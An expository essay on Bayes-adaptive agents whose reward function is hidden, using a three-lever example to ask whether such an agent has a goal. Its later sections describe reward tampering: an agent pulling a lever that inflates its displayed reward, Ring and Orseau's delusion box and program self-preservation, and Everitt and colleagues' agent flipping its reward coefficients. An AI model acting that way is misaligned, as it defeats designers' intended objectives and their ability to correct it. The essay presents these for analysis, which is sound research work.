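# What a Bayes-adaptive agent optimizes when its reward function is hidden, and whether that is a goal

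## An agent that must find out what is rewarded

A Bayes-adaptive agent starts out not knowing which of several reward functions its environment has. It assigns each candidate a probability, revises the probabilities as it acts and observes, and chooses actions to maximize the total reward it expects, including reward it can gain later by using what it learns. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems can learn to act well from numerical feedback, though it developed earlier in statistics and control engineering. It is natural to describe such an agent as pursuing whatever its current environment rewards, but it takes some care to tell whether that is a goal the agent has or only a convenient summary of what it does.

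### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a game board. It takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that picks the action. A policy can depend on only the present state or on the history, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). An agent that has to learn during an episode needs its history, because it can reach the same state in two runs after seeing very different evidence.

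The word "reward" can mean either the reward signal, which is the number the agent receives at each step, or the reward function, which is the rule that fixes how much each state and action is worth in a given environment. The signal ordinarily equals the function's value, but the two can differ. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of the field, presents two pictures of where reward comes from. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the environment sends the agent a reward signal. In a more general picture near the start of the overview, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with a goal it holds. An engineer can usually move between these pictures without trouble, but someone asking what the agent is after has to be more careful, because the first places the source of reward in the environment and the second places it in the agent.

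The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards often count for less, because a discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example the factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. When the length of the episode is fixed and known, the factor can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum.

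The hidden parameter θ determines which reward function holds in the current environment. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent gives to the values of θ before it has observed anything, and the posterior is the set it gives them after an observation. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each value is its prior probability multiplied by the probability that this value would have produced the observation, rescaled so that the posterior probabilities sum to 1.

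Van Hee (1978), in a monograph on controlling processes whose laws the controller does not fully know, allows two interpretations of the prior. It can be a probability distribution, as if θ had been drawn at random, or a set of weights expressing how much the decision-maker thinks each possible value matters. Some weighting is hard to avoid, because no single strategy is best for every value of θ except in trivial problems. Choosing the best strategy overall therefore requires a view on how to trade off performance under different values.

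An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. For someone who saves money to travel, saving is an instrumental goal. If tickets became free, that person would stop saving but still want to travel.

### Three levers and ten pulls

Suppose a room has a red lever, a blue lever and a grey lever, and the agent gets ten pulls. A hidden parameter θ is either "red" or "blue", each with prior probability 1/2, and stays the same for all ten pulls. If θ is "red", the red lever gives a reward of 1 and the blue lever gives 0. If θ is "blue", these rewards are swapped. The grey lever always gives 0.6. The agent sees the reward from every pull and knows the whole set-up except the value of θ. There is no discounting, so its return is the sum of the ten rewards.

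Problems of this kind are called bandits, after slot machines. They are simple because a pull changes what the agent knows but not the room. They also have practical uses. The running example in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) is an online retailer that can keep showing customers the product that looks most profitable so far, or try other products to find out how customers respond. The lever room is also a very small case of what Murphy calls a contextual Markov decision process, whose rewards and dynamics depend on a hidden parameter that stays fixed during the episode. A video game that generates a new level for every episode is a larger case.

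An optimal policy is to pull red first, then stay with red for the remaining nine pulls if the payoff is 1 and switch to blue if it is 0. Starting with blue and switching to red after a payoff of 0 is equally good. One pull is enough because the payoffs are noiseless. A payoff of 1 from the red lever has probability 1 if θ is "red" and probability 0 if θ is "blue", so observing it raises the agent's probability for "red" from 1/2 to 1 by Bayes' rule. A payoff of 0 lowers it to 0.

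An agent that cares only about the next reward pulls the grey lever, because grey gives 0.6 and red gives an expected 0.5. Grey gives 0.6 whatever θ is, so pulling it leaves the posterior at 1/2. The agent then faces the same comparison again, and it pulls grey every time. The Bayes-adaptive agent pulls red first, even though the expected reward is 0.1 lower, because it can use what it learns on the other nine pulls.

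This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and a Bayes-adaptive agent handles it without a separate drive to explore. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe an optimal policy that accounts for both an action's reward and the information it yields, which matters because the agent can use it to get more reward. Finding out θ is therefore an instrumental goal in the lever room. If the same agent had one pull instead of ten, it would pull grey, because it would have no later pull on which to use what it learned.

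The Bayes-adaptive agent has to learn θ, so it wastes one pull in half of all rooms, while an agent that knew θ from the start would waste none. The Bayes-adaptive agent is optimal only among agents that start out knowing as little about θ as it does.

Learning takes longer when payoffs are noisy, but the logic is the same. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, compared a lever that always pays 0.5 with one that pays 1 at an unknown rate and otherwise nothing, using a discount factor of 0.95. Suppose an agent initially considers all rates equally likely, then sees 16 successes and 18 failures. Its best estimate of the rate is about 0.47, below the sure 0.5, but pulling the uncertain lever again is still optimal by a small margin, with a value of 10.088 against 10.084. The uncertain lever is better because the agent can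 drop it if the results stay poor and keep it if they turn out well.

Guez and colleagues also built a case with many hidden numbers instead of one hidden colour. Their agent walks on an endless grid where some cells hold a reward of 1. Each row and each column has its own hidden number, and the chance that a cell holds a reward is the product of its row's and column's numbers, so each cell the agent visits gives evidence about the others in its row and column. They ran their planning method with the correct prior and with a prior whose row and column settings were swapped, and the agent with the correct prior collected more reward. In this field, "optimal" always means optimal given a prior, so an agent can plan correctly from a prior that does not fit its environment.

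### Where the idea comes from

In 1956 Bradt and colleagues analyzed a gambler who knows the payout rates of two machines but not which machine has which rate. Without the randomness, this is the choice between red and blue. In 1959 Bellman and Kalaba, in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, combined the physical state of a process with an "information pattern" that changes as observations come in, which turned learning into ordinary planning over a larger set of states. Martin wrote a book on the subject, *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), and Van Hee reports that its examples took a great deal of computing with only two states and two actions. Duff, whose work gave the Bayes-adaptive model its present name, looked for approximations in *Optimal learning* (2002) because the number of combined states grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans. From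 2016 researchers at DeepMind, and separately at Berkeley and OpenAI, trained recurrent networks, which have a memory, on many related tasks until the networks could adapt to a new task without any change to their weights. This is called meta-learning, and nobody writes Bayes' rule into the network. Murphy notes that recurrent policies do not usually plan to gather information, since they have no explicit representation of uncertainty, but meta-learning can produce that behavior.

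Much of this work assumes that the agent knows the reward function but not the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state. Guez and colleagues set up their general model this way, as do Ghavamzadeh and colleagues when they first present Duff's. But early work also considered unknown rewards. Bellman and Kalaba list "the over-all purpose of the process" among the things a controller may not know. Kalaba's *Some aspects of adaptive control processes* (1959) covers the control of a system whose objective the controller only partly knows. The second part of Silver's thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963), covers processes with known dynamics and uncertain rewards, with priors on the rewards that are updated by Bayes' rule. More recently, *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines both kinds of uncertainty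 by defining the Bayes-adaptive problem with a joint posterior over dynamics and rewards.

Whether the reward function is known or hidden matters a lot for questions about goals. An agent that knows its reward function has one thing to pursue and learns how to get it, while an agent that doesn't seems, at least from outside, to learn what to pursue.

### Two readings of the same agent

On one reading, the agent in the lever room has one constant goal, which is to do what the current environment rewards. Pulling red in one room and blue in another is a means to that goal. When the agent switches to blue after a payoff of 0, only its beliefs have changed.

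On the other reading, "it does what the current environment rewards" describes the agent's behavior and leaves open what the agent wants, or whether it wants anything. The best policy can be written as an instruction that mentions neither reward nor θ: pull red, keep pulling red if the number that appears is a 1, otherwise pull blue. A simple switch could carry that out. An observer who described the switch as pursuing whatever the room rewards would predict every pull correctly, but the switch itself need not have that goal.

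The standard definitions do not settle the matter. Duff defines optimal learning as "a pattern of behavior" with the highest expected total reward over a distribution of environments. This defines learning by its results, so it would cover the switch. Murphy writes that the agent's goal is to maximize the sum of expected rewards, but "goal" there refers to the problem the agent is being designed to solve. In the same overview, Murphy describes the reward function as something the user defines to encourage a desired behavior, so the goal could be the user's.

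The "reward hypothesis" does not establish the first reading. The hypothesis, which Murphy credits to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a received reward. Murphy comments that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", which is close to the point in dispute. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies that anyone can restate a goal as the maximization of some reward, but not that whatever collects the most reward in a given set of rooms has that reward as its goal.

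Both readings predict the same pulls in rooms like the ones the agent was built or trained for. They predict different pulls if the levers pay as before but the display that shows the payoffs is blank. An agent whose goal is to do what the room rewards, and which understands that it will see nothing, should pull grey ten times, since a sure 0.6 beats an even chance of 1 when there is no way to learn. The switch pulls red, sees no 1, and then pulls blue nine times. The two could also behave differently in a room where the agent can alter the number on the display. Someone who has watched the agent only in ordinary rooms therefore needs to know more than that it does what its environment rewards before deciding whether to put it in one of these rooms.

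## Writing down what the agent maximizes

The agent and the switch from the lever room make the same pulls, so the pulls alone can't show what either is after. For the agent, we can also look at the quantity it uses to compare policies. The formula for that quantity fits on one line and can be arranged in two ways, one that makes the agent look unsure of its goal and one that makes it look entirely sure.

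### The objective and the update

Pretend for a moment that some particular value of θ is the true one. A policy $\pi$ acting in that environment produces each complete history $h$ with some probability $P(h \mid \pi, \theta)$. In the lever room, $h$ is a list of ten pulls together with whatever the agent saw after each. Write $G_\theta(h)$ for the return of that history under the reward function $R_\theta$, meaning the (possibly discounted) sum of $R_\theta(s,a)$ over the states and actions in $h$. Averaging $G_\theta(h)$ over histories gives the expected return of $\pi$ in that environment. Since the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, it averages a second time, over the prior $b_0$:

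$$J(\pi) = \sum_\theta b_0(\theta) \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \theta)\, G_\theta(h)$$

A Bayes-adaptive policy maximizes $J$. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues, 2021) uses the same objective with a joint prior over reward functions and dynamics, so θ can determine both. It also separates the length of the task from the period over which return is summed. If a task lasts $H$ steps and the agent plays it $N$ times in the same environment, the sum can run over all $N \times H$ steps, so what the agent learns in the first round can increase its return in every later one.

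To find the best policy, one has to know how the agent's beliefs will move. Suppose it holds the belief $b$, takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives the reward signal $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an update that amounts to

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, P_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\, P_\theta(r \mid s,a)$$

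which is Bayes' rule, with ∝ standing for the final rescaling. The second factor is the probability of the new state if θ holds, and the last is the probability of the reward. Nothing in the lever room moves, so there the second factor is the same for "red" and "blue" and drops out. All the learning comes from $r$. The agent's own choice of action is not evidence about θ, because the agent made that choice using only a history it already had.

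The older models, which assume a known reward function, lack the last factor. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues say people prefer those models because dynamics are often hard to model in advance, while the designer sets the reward function from knowledge of the domain. Extending the models to unknown rewards only requires adding the reward parameters to the posterior and picking a prior that is easy to update. For a reward that is always 0 or 1, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, which is updated by counting ones and zeros.

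*Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2018) also lets the hidden variable θ affect reward, but its belief update uses only states and actions. If θ affects only reward, the agent's belief never changes from its prior unless the designer makes the payoff part of the visible state. Giving an agent a hidden reward function and letting it learn which one it has are therefore separate modeling choices.

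### Belief states

Before its fourth pull, the agent can base its choice on the belief state $(s,b)$, the physical state together with the current posterior, because the posterior contains everything in the history that bears on θ. Guez and colleagues, who keep the whole history in place of the posterior, explain that this turns uncertainty about the model into uncertainty about the current state of a larger process whose rules the agent knows. This larger process is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

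The larger process needs rewards of its own, and it gets them by averaging:

$$R^+(s,b,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R_\theta(s,a)$$

When the posterior is 1/2, the averaged reward is 0.5 for red, 0.5 for blue and 0.6 for grey. After a payoff of 1 from red, it is 1 for red, 0 for blue and still 0.6 for grey. $R^+$ is a single fixed table with a row for each belief, so the payoff moves the agent to a different row without changing the agent's reward function.

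Papers differ slightly on which belief they use to average the reward. Chen and colleagues use the belief before the action, and Zintgraf and colleagues use the one after it. For a first pull of red, the belief before the action gives an average reward of 0.5, while the belief after it gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, which also averages 0.5. The choice never changes the value of a policy, because the average of the possible posteriors is always the prior.

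The best value obtainable from a belief state satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R^+(s,b,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',r} P(s',r \mid s,b,a)\, V(s',b') \Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $b'$ is the updated posterior, and the probabilities of $s'$ and $r$ are also averages over θ. An action's value is its average immediate reward plus the discounted value of the belief state it leads to, so the agent needs no separate drive to explore.

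In the lever room, the equation reduces to a calculation on the number of pulls left. Let $V_n$ be the best expected return with $n$ pulls left and the posterior still at 1/2. An agent that knows θ gets $n$ from $n$ pulls. Pulling red is therefore worth 0.5 now plus $n-1$ later, because the payoff reveals θ. Pulling grey is worth 0.6 now plus $V_{n-1}$ later, because the agent learns nothing from it. With one pull left, grey is worth more than red, 0.6 to 0.5. With two left, red is worth more, 1.5 to 1.2. With ten left, red is still worth more, 9.5 to 9.1, where 9.1 is the expected return from pulling grey once and then starting to explore.

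The lever room has only three reachable beliefs, so one can solve it by hand. Larger problems have far too many beliefs for that, and Zintgraf and colleagues call the exact solution "hopelessly intractable" for most interesting problems. Working systems approximate it, sometimes by planning and sometimes by training a network on many environments.

### One function that never changes

The double average in $J$ runs over θ first and histories second. Reversing the order changes the picture a good deal. By the definition of conditional probability,

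$$b_0(\theta)\, P(h \mid \pi,\theta) = P(h \mid \pi)\, P(\theta \mid h)$$

where $P(h \mid \pi)$ is the probability of the history averaged over θ. The posterior $P(\theta \mid h)$ doesn't depend on the policy. A policy contributes only the probabilities of its own actions given what the agent has seen, and these are the same for every θ, so they cancel in the rescaling. Substituting into $J$ gives

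$$J(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, U(h), \qquad U(h) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, G_\theta(h)$$

This is just the law of total expectation, but $U$ is an ordinary function of complete histories, and the prior, the reward functions and the observation probabilities determine it before the agent acts. An agent that maximizes expected return under a hidden reward function therefore also maximizes the expected value of $U$, a function it knows with certainty, and its uncertainty about reward becomes part of its state.

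Suppose the display shows the rewards. If red gives 1 on all ten pulls, the posterior puts probability 1 on "red" and $U$ is 10. If red gives 0 on the first pull and blue gives 1 on the next nine, $U$ is 9. Each of these histories has probability 1/2 under the best policy, so the expected value of $U$ is 9.5. If the display is blank, the posterior stays at 1/2 whatever the agent does, and $U$ is the sum of 0.5 for each red or blue pull and 0.6 for each grey pull.

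So blanking the display changes $U$, although the levers pay exactly as before. We could instead define the goal as $G_\theta(h)$, taken as a function of both θ and the history. That function is the same in both rooms, and only the agent's information differs. In each room, the same policy is optimal under either definition. Under both, the agent keeps the same goal when red pays 0 and it switches to blue.

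Daniel Dewey proposed an early version of this construction in *Learning What to Value* (2011). According to the LessWrong page *value learning*, he suggested giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of one fixed at the start, each with a probability that depends on the agent's history of interaction.

The weights have to be probabilities given the complete history. If the agent instead scores every possible future with its current posterior, each red or blue pull counts as 0.5, whatever the agent will have seen by then. The plan "pull red, then stay or switch" seems to be worth 5 when it is really worth 9.5, so the agent pulls grey. Such an agent can also disagree with its later self. Suppose the display is blank, but a light will show the value of θ after the first pull. By the agent's initial weights, pulling grey and then following the light is worth 0.6 + 4.5 = 5.1,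 while pulling grey throughout is worth 6. At the start, the agent would therefore prefer its later self to ignore the light, but its later self will follow it.

The forum post *Reward function learning: the value function* gives an example of this kind of conflict. A household robot doesn't know at first whether its job is cooking or washing, and entering a room settles which it is. The robot initially plans to do both, with an expected value of 0.6. But after cooking, it is certain that cooking was the job, so it stops. By its initial weights, that result is worth only 0.45. Weighting by the complete history removes the conflict.

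The existence of $U$ proves less than one might hope. Another forum post, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, points out that if rewards may depend on the history of observations, it is easy to make any given policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what that policy prescribes. In this sense, the switch in the lever room and a stone both maximize a function of histories. But $U$ has some content because it comes from parts that one can vary separately: a prior, a set of reward functions, and an account of what the agent can observe.

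### When no evidence can arrive

People often care about payoffs they never see. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. The result matters to Alice, but she usually doesn't see it.

When the display in the lever room is blank, the best policy is to pull grey ten times, which earns 6. Any ten pulls of red and blue earn 5 on average. Yet grey is not the best lever under either value of θ. Ten red pulls would earn 10 if θ is "red", and ten blue pulls would earn 10 if θ is "blue". The agent is therefore certain that another lever would earn more, but it is right to keep pulling grey because it doesn't know which one.

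The general result behind this is simple to state. Suppose that for every policy the probability of each history is the same under all values of θ, so that no history carries any evidence about θ. Then the policies that maximize $J$ are exactly those that maximize expected return under the mean reward function,

$$\bar R(s,a) = \sum_\theta b_0(\theta)\, R_\theta(s,a)$$

For the proof, note that $P(h \mid \pi,\theta)$ no longer depends on θ, so it comes out of the sum over θ:

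$$J(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_\theta b_0(\theta)\, G_\theta(h)$$

Each $G_\theta(h)$ is a discounted sum of rewards. The average of sums is the sum of the averages, so the inner sum is the return of $h$ under the mean reward function $\bar R$, and the whole expression is the expected return of $\pi$ under $\bar R$. In the lever room, $\bar R$ assigns the levers rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6.

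In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved a version of this for a system that watches an expert, infers a probability distribution over the reward functions the expert might be pursuing, and then chooses its own policy. They write the value of a policy from a given starting state as a weighted sum of the rewards of all states, where each weight measures how often the policy visits that state, with later visits counting for less. The weights don't depend on the reward function, so averaging over reward functions only replaces each reward by its mean. They state the theorem for a family of loss functions. Linearity isn't enough to prove it for all of them, but it is enough for expected return, the case that matters here.

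Probabilities over reward functions therefore act as plain weights. The forum post *You know you have to maximise 0.5R1+0.5R2* argues that, for an agent that expects to learn nothing more about its reward, it makes no difference whether the 0.5s are the chances that each reward function is the right one or the importance of each. The candidate reward functions also can't be recovered from their mean. An agent that gives even odds to "red gives 1.5 and blue gives −0.5" and to the reverse has the same mean reward function as the agent in the lever room, and it also pulls grey. A commenter objected that a real person would run an experiment to measure the reward. That is a fair description of what people do, but the result holds only where no experiment is possible.

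*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes that replacing an unseen reward with its expected value preserves every policy's expected utility but not its regret, which is how much less the agent gets than an agent that knew the true environment from the start. The mean reward function is therefore enough for choosing a policy, but not for measuring how much the agent loses through ignorance. In the blank room the regret is 10 − 6 = 4. After the replacement, even the fully informed agent would face payoffs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so it would also pull grey and the regret would be 0.

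Solving for the mean reward function is a mistake when evidence can arrive. With the display working, an agent that planned as if its beliefs would never change would pull grey ten times and earn 6 when it could have earned 9.5. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) treats planning over belief states and evaluating a policy under a given distribution of models as different decision problems, because only the first counts the value of learning. Approximate methods often start from the second, simpler problem anyway. For example, *EUBRL* (2025) defines the Bayes-optimal policy over belief states but calls full planning typically intractable, and instead repeatedly solves the averaged problem as the posterior changes.

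Thompson sampling, another popular shortcut, errs in the opposite direction. It draws one value of θ from the posterior and follows the best policy for that value until the next draw. The agent never pulls grey, because grey is not best for any value it could draw. In the blank room it earns 5. Thompson sampling can be slow even when the agent does get evidence. Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches on a grid with a goal in an unknown cell. The Bayes-optimal agent sweeps through the possible cells, and from its second episode it does as well as an agent that knew the goal's position from the start. The sampling agent walks to a guessed cell, then guesses again, and needs six episodes to do as well.

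The phrase "it pursues whatever the environment rewards" fits Thompson sampling rather well, since at any moment the agent is pursuing what some candidate environment rewards most. The Bayes-adaptive agent in the blank room instead hedges among the candidate environments.

### What information is worth

Suppose the display is blank, but the agent may use one of its ten pulls on an inspection that reveals θ and pays nothing. It then pulls the correct lever nine times and earns 9. The cases so far compare as follows.

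| Situation | Best policy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pulls, agent knows θ | the paying lever every time | 10 |
| Ten pulls, visible payoffs | red first, then stay or switch | 9.5 |
| Ten pulls, blank display, inspection available | inspect, then the paying lever | 9 |
| Ten pulls, blank display | grey every time | 6 |
| One pull, visible payoffs | grey | 0.6 |

The value of a piece of information is how much it raises the best expected return. Learning θ for free before the first pull is worth 4 when the display is blank and 0.5 when it works. So the agent should inspect in the blank room, where inspecting raises its expected return from 6 to 9, but not in the ordinary one, where inspecting would lower it from 9.5 to 9. The choice also depends on the length of the episode: with a blank display and $n$ pulls, inspecting earns $n-1$ and grey earns $0.6n$, so inspecting is better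 when there are at least three pulls.

Free information never has negative value for an agent of this kind. The agent can always ignore what it learns and keep its old plan, so its best plan with the information is at least as good as its best plan without it. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, trace this result to Good (1967) and give two conditions for it: the agent gives up nothing to get the information, and its acts don't alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. The lever room meets the second condition because θ is fixed before the first pull. If pulling a lever could change θ, the guarantee would no longer hold.

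Most evidence is not as clean as a noiseless payoff. Suppose an inspection gives a reading of "red" or "blue" that is right with probability 0.8. Starting from 1/2, one reading of "red" gives

$$P(\text{red}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

and a second reading of "red" gives

$$P(\text{red}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} = \frac{16}{17}$$

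or about 0.94. In terms of odds, each favorable reading multiplies the odds on "red" by 4, from 1 to 1, to 4 to 1, to 16 to 1. A "red" followed by a "blue" brings the agent back to 1/2.

Now suppose the display is blank and the agent has ten pulls in all, but each reading uses up one pull. After one reading, the agent has nine pulls left, each worth 0.8 on the lever the reading favors. The total of 7.2 beats the 6 it would get from grey, so it should take the reading. If it takes a second reading and the two agree, it will pull the same lever as before, with more confidence. If they disagree, it is back where it started with fewer pulls. Even allowing for a third reading after a disagreement, the expected return from taking a second is about 6.9, so the agent should stop after one reading and start pulling. With a hundred pulls, a second reading would be worth taking.

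Some practical methods reward exploration directly. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a 1999 method by Dearden and colleagues that looks one step ahead and chooses the action with the highest sum of expected return and estimated value of information. This sum approximates the Bellman equation. In the exact objective, the expected return already includes the value of information, so adding it again would count it twice.

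### What the objective commits the agent to

Maximizing $J$ makes the agent neutral toward risk. If the grey lever is removed from the blank room, ten red pulls earn 10 or 0 with equal probability, while five red and five blue pulls earn exactly 5. The agent is indifferent between these plans, but a designer who cares about bad outcomes might prefer the sure 5. Lee and colleagues discuss robust methods, which maximize the worst-case return and would choose the sure 5, but which can become overly conservative when the worst case is extreme. Chen and colleagues keep the belief state and subtract a penalty from the reward where their learned models disagree, so their agent no longer maximizes plain expected return.

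The objective also needs a common scale for comparing returns under different values of θ. If the agent knows θ, the scale doesn't affect its choice, because multiplying every payoff in "blue" rooms by ten leaves the ranking of the levers in those rooms unchanged. But the scale can change the choice of an agent that doesn't know θ. In the blank room, the same multiplication makes the mean payoffs 0.5 for red, 5 for blue and 3.3 for grey, so the agent switches from grey to blue. It switches even though nothing it could observe has changed, and raising the probability of "blue" far enough would have had the same effect.

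It is disputed whether a common scale always exists when the candidates are values rather than machines. London and Mohseni discuss the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held in 1990 that an agent may have no unique way to trade off its values, and that such an agent should consider every possible weighting. In the blank room, this approach permits all three levers, since each is best under some weighting. The Bayes-adaptive agent does not have this freedom because its prior already fixes the weights.

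Exploration matters to the agent only for its effect on return, so it can be rational for the agent never to find out what its environment rewards most. If grey gave a reward of 0.96, ten grey pulls would yield 9.6 and exploring would yield 9.5. The agent would then pull grey every time, even with a working display and even if one exploratory pull would reveal what the environment rewards most. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe an algorithm that performs close to the Bayes-optimal policy but, in some environments, may never find the policy that is best there.

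The objective doesn't specify the prior or which candidate reward functions it includes. This agent is uncertain about a fact, since θ is a feature of the room. London and Mohseni argue that uncertainty about one's own values doesn't reduce to uncertainty about facts. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and see only two options, to divide it or to fight over it. On reflection they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide it in a way neither had considered. This could be treated as learning one more fact, but only if the list of possibilities included it from the start. If the prior leaves out a reward function, updating by Bayes' rule can't add it later.

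In ordinary rooms the switch also achieves the maximum of $J$, so the objective doesn't require anything inside the agent to correspond to it. The objective counts what a pull is worth, $R_\theta(s,a)$, while the update uses the reward signal $r$. This difference matters when the display is blank. The agent that maximizes $J$ then pulls grey for payoffs it will never see, whereas an agent that cared only about numbers on the display would have no reason to prefer any lever.

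## Locating reward: the signal, the hidden function, or something the agent can steer

When the display in the lever room works, every reading equals the actual payoff, so an agent that counts readings pulls the same levers as an agent that counts payoffs. An observer could say that both pursue whatever the environment rewards, but that would mean readings for the first agent and payoffs for the second.

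An agent's "reward" can mean the reward signal or the hidden reward function, for which the signal is only evidence. If the agent learns its reward function from people or events that it can affect, "reward" can also mean whichever function it ends up learning. A Bayes-adaptive agent can have any of these in its objective.

Textbook wording tends to treat reward as the signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states the hypothesis in terms of the sum of "a received scalar signal". In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx instead recommends treating reward signals as information about a latent value, not as the value itself.

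### A lever that changes the display

In a variant of this example, the room also has a black lever, and the agent knows what it does. Pulling it uses one of the ten pulls, pays nothing and shows nothing. After that, the display reads 2 on every pull, while the other levers pay as before.

Write $r_t$ for the reading after pull $t$ and $a_t$ for the lever. The two agents maximize

$$J_{\text{signal}} = E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_{\text{function}} = E\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(a_t)\Big]$$

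These are equal for every policy that leaves the black lever alone, but the black lever separates them.

| Plan | Expected sum of readings | Expected sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Red first, then stay or switch | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Black first, then grey | 18 | 5.4 |
| Red first, black second, then the paying lever | 16.5 | 8.5 |

The agent that counts readings pulls black at once and gets 18. The agent that counts payoffs refuses, because if it pulled black first, it could never learn θ, and its best option would be nine grey pulls for 5.4. Pulling black after learning θ would waste only one pull, but the agent would still gain nothing from it.

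The agent that pulls black has the same prior and update rule as the other agent, and it knows that the readings of 2 no longer measure payoffs. It pulls black because its objective contains $r_t$ where the other agent's contains $R_\theta(a_t)$.

An agent that leaves the black lever alone may still be optimizing the readings. If black made the display read 1 instead of 2, nine readings would total only 9, less than 9.5, so both agents would ignore it. To tell the agents apart, the false readings must add up to more than the true readings they replace.

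*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small test environments a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaves as intended. In the lever room, the column of payoffs serves as the performance function for the agent that counts readings.

### Full control over the inputs

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), placed a "delusion box" between an agent's senses and its environment. The box at first passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace them with anything. Their agents are versions of AIXI, an idealized agent that puts a prior over all computable environments and plans perfectly. AIXI can't run on any real computer, but it shows what unlimited Bayesian reasoning would do with a given objective. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*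 describes AIXI as a Bayes-optimal reinforcement learner that eventually hijacks its reward.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that a delusion box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Programming the box to output 1 forever is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent gets full reward whenever there is no box. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, once

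$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is 2/3. If it earns 0.95, the threshold is about 0.95, so an agent that is already doing well may wait until it is nearly sure.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents that don't maximize reward. A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a condition on its observations, programs the box to output the shortest sequence that satisfies the condition, if that is quicker than reaching the goal without it. A prediction-seeking agent has the box output something easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns little about the environment from a sequence it wrote itself, so the optimal version doesn't use the box consistently.

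The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal to inflate, but it still uses the box. Replacing reward with a goal therefore doesn't prevent this if the goal refers only to what the agent observes.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They argue that, under some simplifying conditions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its program intact. The box already supplies maximum reward, so the agent can lose reward only if it loses the program that operates the box. They present most of these results as arguments rather than formal proofs.

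### Rocks, diamonds and a user who can correct the agent

The black lever and the delusion box change what the agent observes. An agent may also be able to change the rule that turns the state of the world into reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its reward at each step is

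$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designers want diamonds, so they intend the diamond coefficient to be +1 and the rock coefficient to be −1. By mistake, the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks instead. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both coefficients. Each coefficient also has its own tile on the grid, and standing on that tile flips the coefficient between −1 and +1.

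Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so raises its reward. To find such goals, they draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. The agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that variable, to the reward the agent counts, though such a path doesn't guarantee the goal.

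A standard agent counts whatever reward it will receive at each step, so its actions can affect its reward by changing the coefficients. In the grid, the optimal standard agent makes both coefficients +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

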